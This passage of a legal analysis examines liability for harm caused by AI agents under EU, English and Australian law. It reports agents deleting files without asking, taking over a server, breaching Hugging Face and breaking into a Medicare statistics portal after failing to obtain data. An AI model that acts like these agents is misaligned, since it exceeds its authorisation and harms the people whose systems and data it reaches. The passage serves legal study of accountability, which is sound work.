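A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the system card for the teacher's agent recorded that the agent sometimes deleted files without asking, she could use the card to show that the fault was in the product and not in her instructions.

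The developer could be liable even if it had warned everyone. According to the preamble, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". Warnings still matter, because the court must consider how the manufacturer presented the product. A clear on-screen message telling the teacher to make a backup would probably help the developer more than a sentence in a long technical document she had no reason to read.

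A claimant could not win just by showing that a newer model deletes fewer files, because the existence of a better product does not in itself make the older one defective. The older model's own results are therefore more useful to her than comparisons like those between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

A report can also defeat one of the manufacturer's main defences. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The preamble measures this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company knew. A claimant can therefore use one developer's report against another. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study would be an obvious one to cite, because it also tested other companies' models.

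This standard partly solves the incentive problem Rane identified, because a developer that never tested its agent gains nothing from its ignorance if a competent test would have found the fault.

The relevant period can also continue after the sale, for as long as the manufacturer can update the product. A report published in March 2027 might therefore defeat the defence for an accident in June, even if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was sold in January.

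The parties would probably argue about how specifically to describe the defect. It was common knowledge by 2026 that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but a particular way of misreading a folder name might be new. The preamble favours the claimant, because under it a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

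Publishing does have one advantage for the developer. A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A report that identifies the defect and who was responsible could start that period.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The teacher would still need evidence that only the developer has. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and even to compile new documents. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Several rebuttable presumptions also make her case easier to prove.

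| What has happened | What the court presumes | How a developer's report might help |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | It may reveal which logs and tests exist |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | It may describe the missing safeguard |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | Similar failures make user error less likely |
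| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Earlier incidents show what damage is typical |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Test results may show that a defect is likely |

The last presumption could matter most for AI. The preamble uses AI as an example, saying that a claimant does not have to explain a system's inner workings or prove how their complexity makes the case harder. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and a result from a contrived test might not be enough.

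Germany has gone further on disclosure, and its courts will be able to order third parties such as suppliers to provide evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). These third parties could include a testing contractor like Irregular. However, they may withhold their trade secrets, and the court will not presume a defect if they refuse to cooperate.

### Why Hugging Face would have to look elsewhere

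Hugging Face could not bring a claim under the directive. It is a company, it used its data for business, and most of its known loss was the cost of responding to the attack, which the preamble excludes as pure economic loss. Copying data also does not count as destroying it. The breach happened before the new rules apply, and OpenAI never put the main model involved on the market. The directive does cover a product that a company uses commercially in the EU without selling it, but OpenAI would argue that a test inside its own research network does not qualify.

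A breached company would have to rely on contract law, data protection law or ordinary national fault-based law, all of which the directive leaves in place. Results would vary by country. French law in principle compensates any loss caused by fault, including purely financial loss. German law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property, so a company there would have to argue that its data qualifies.

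In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which businesses could also have used. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably made little difference to Hugging Face. An internal research model would not obviously have counted as high-risk, and nobody seriously doubts that OpenAI's agents caused the breach. Hugging Face would still have had to prove fault.

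### The state of national laws

EU directives take effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with fewer than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany has since published its Act, on 27 October. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December.

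If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to use the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Finland does not allow the defence based on the state of knowledge, so a Finnish claimant would not need a report to defeat it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the presumption about difficult proof, and Reed Smith suggests this wording may conflict with the directive.

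### Foresight in English law

The leading authority on foreseeability in English law, *The Wagon Mound* (1961), came from Australia. A ship of that name spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and it spread to a wharf where men were welding. Hot metal set fire to floating waste, which ignited the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held that they were not liable for the fire because they were responsible only for the kind of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen.

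Five years later, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won in the same court. Their evidence, unlike the wharf owner's, showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire. The wharf's owner had been reluctant to argue this because its own welders had started the fire. Foreseeability therefore depended partly on what each claimant could prove about the knowledge available in 1951. A developer's report could make a similar difference if one victim sued before it was published and another afterwards.

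In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that hospital staff had not been negligent because the danger was not known at the time of the accident. Two patients were paralysed in 1947 by a spinal anaesthetic. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A textbook first drew attention to this danger in 1951. Lord Justice Denning wrote that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", but added that a hospital that made the same mistake after the warning would be negligent.

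*Roe* would help OpenAI less than Anthropic, although OpenAI's phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" suggests the same reasoning. The hospital staff in *Roe* had no sign that anything was wrong, whereas OpenAI's staff resumed testing after seeing agents reach the internet and take over a server. Anthropic's January break-in happened before any developer had publicly reported one like it.

English negligence law, like California's, generally does not compensate purely financial loss, so an English court would probably reject much of Hugging Face's claim on that ground too.

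### The Law Commission's work

In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper warning of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm an AI system causes, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The Commission made no proposals, but it raised what it called the "perhaps radical" option of making AI systems legal persons, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. One argument in favour was that this would separate developers from liability and so encourage innovation. That separation would disadvantage victims unless the law also required the system to have money or insurance.

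The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes a more relaxed view. Its draft statement concludes that existing principles, mainly negligence, can deal with harm from AI, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement*. The two positions are compatible, because negligence law can apply to an AI accident and still leave the victim without compensation, as it did the patients in *Roe*.

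Liability without fault would help some of those victims. Britain has had it for defective products since the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but Pinsent Masons notes that the Act covers physical products supplied to consumers. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on replacing these rules. Its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals to treat AI systems as products, compensate people for destroyed data, and let courts presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. The proposals would keep the existing defences, with changes for digital products. One existing defence protects a producer if, given the state of knowledge, producers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. A rival developer's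 published report would be good evidence against that defence too.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, so any new law will not come soon. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. A person in Belfast may therefore be able to bring a claim over defective software that would not be available in London.

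### The Australian inquiry

Australia's best-known case began in June 2026, when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, at least 29 days later.

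OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government caused some of that further delay, although an email about a "security vulnerability" in a general inbox was easy to mistake for a routine tip.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. He said OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that this "should not have happened" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). He called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*,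 2026).

Kwon said OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. He also said the company had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours the previous week, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. OpenAI credited its new real-time monitoring for the speed, but the earlier lack of such monitoring does not explain the 29-day delay in August and September, when the company already knew about the matter.

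Kwon conceded that the access took place and that OpenAI handled it badly afterwards, but not that OpenAI had been careless before the breach or should have foreseen it. Even a careful company can say that something should not have happened, because that is a judgement about the outcome. Kwon's description of the breaches as accidental also helps OpenAI, because Australia's main offence of accessing restricted data requires that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

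He also did not concede that anyone suffered a loss. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. Services Australia might claim the cost of investigating and repairing its portal, but without injury to a person or damage to property, the claim would face the usual objection to recovering purely economic loss.

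Even the concessions would be hard to use in an Australian court. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a plaintiff can't rely on evidence given to a federal committee to prove that the witness's company was at fault. In New South Wales, an apology does not count as an admission of fault in most civil cases. OpenAI's email of 10 September would be better evidence, because the company wrote it outside Parliament. In it, OpenAI states that a model made the server carry out instructions without using an account or password.

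Neither rule binds a court in California, where the state already cites the Australian incidents in its suit. Kwon is senior enough to speak for OpenAI, so his testimony might be admissible there to show that the company was slow to notify a victim, though it would not show what OpenAI knew in June.

By 1 December, the Australian government had set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. No prosecution or lawsuit over the Medicare incident appears to have followed. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure of such incidents. Such a law would need to specify whom a developer must tell and how quickly, since OpenAI's email reached the right agency but took days to reach anyone responsible for national cybersecurity.
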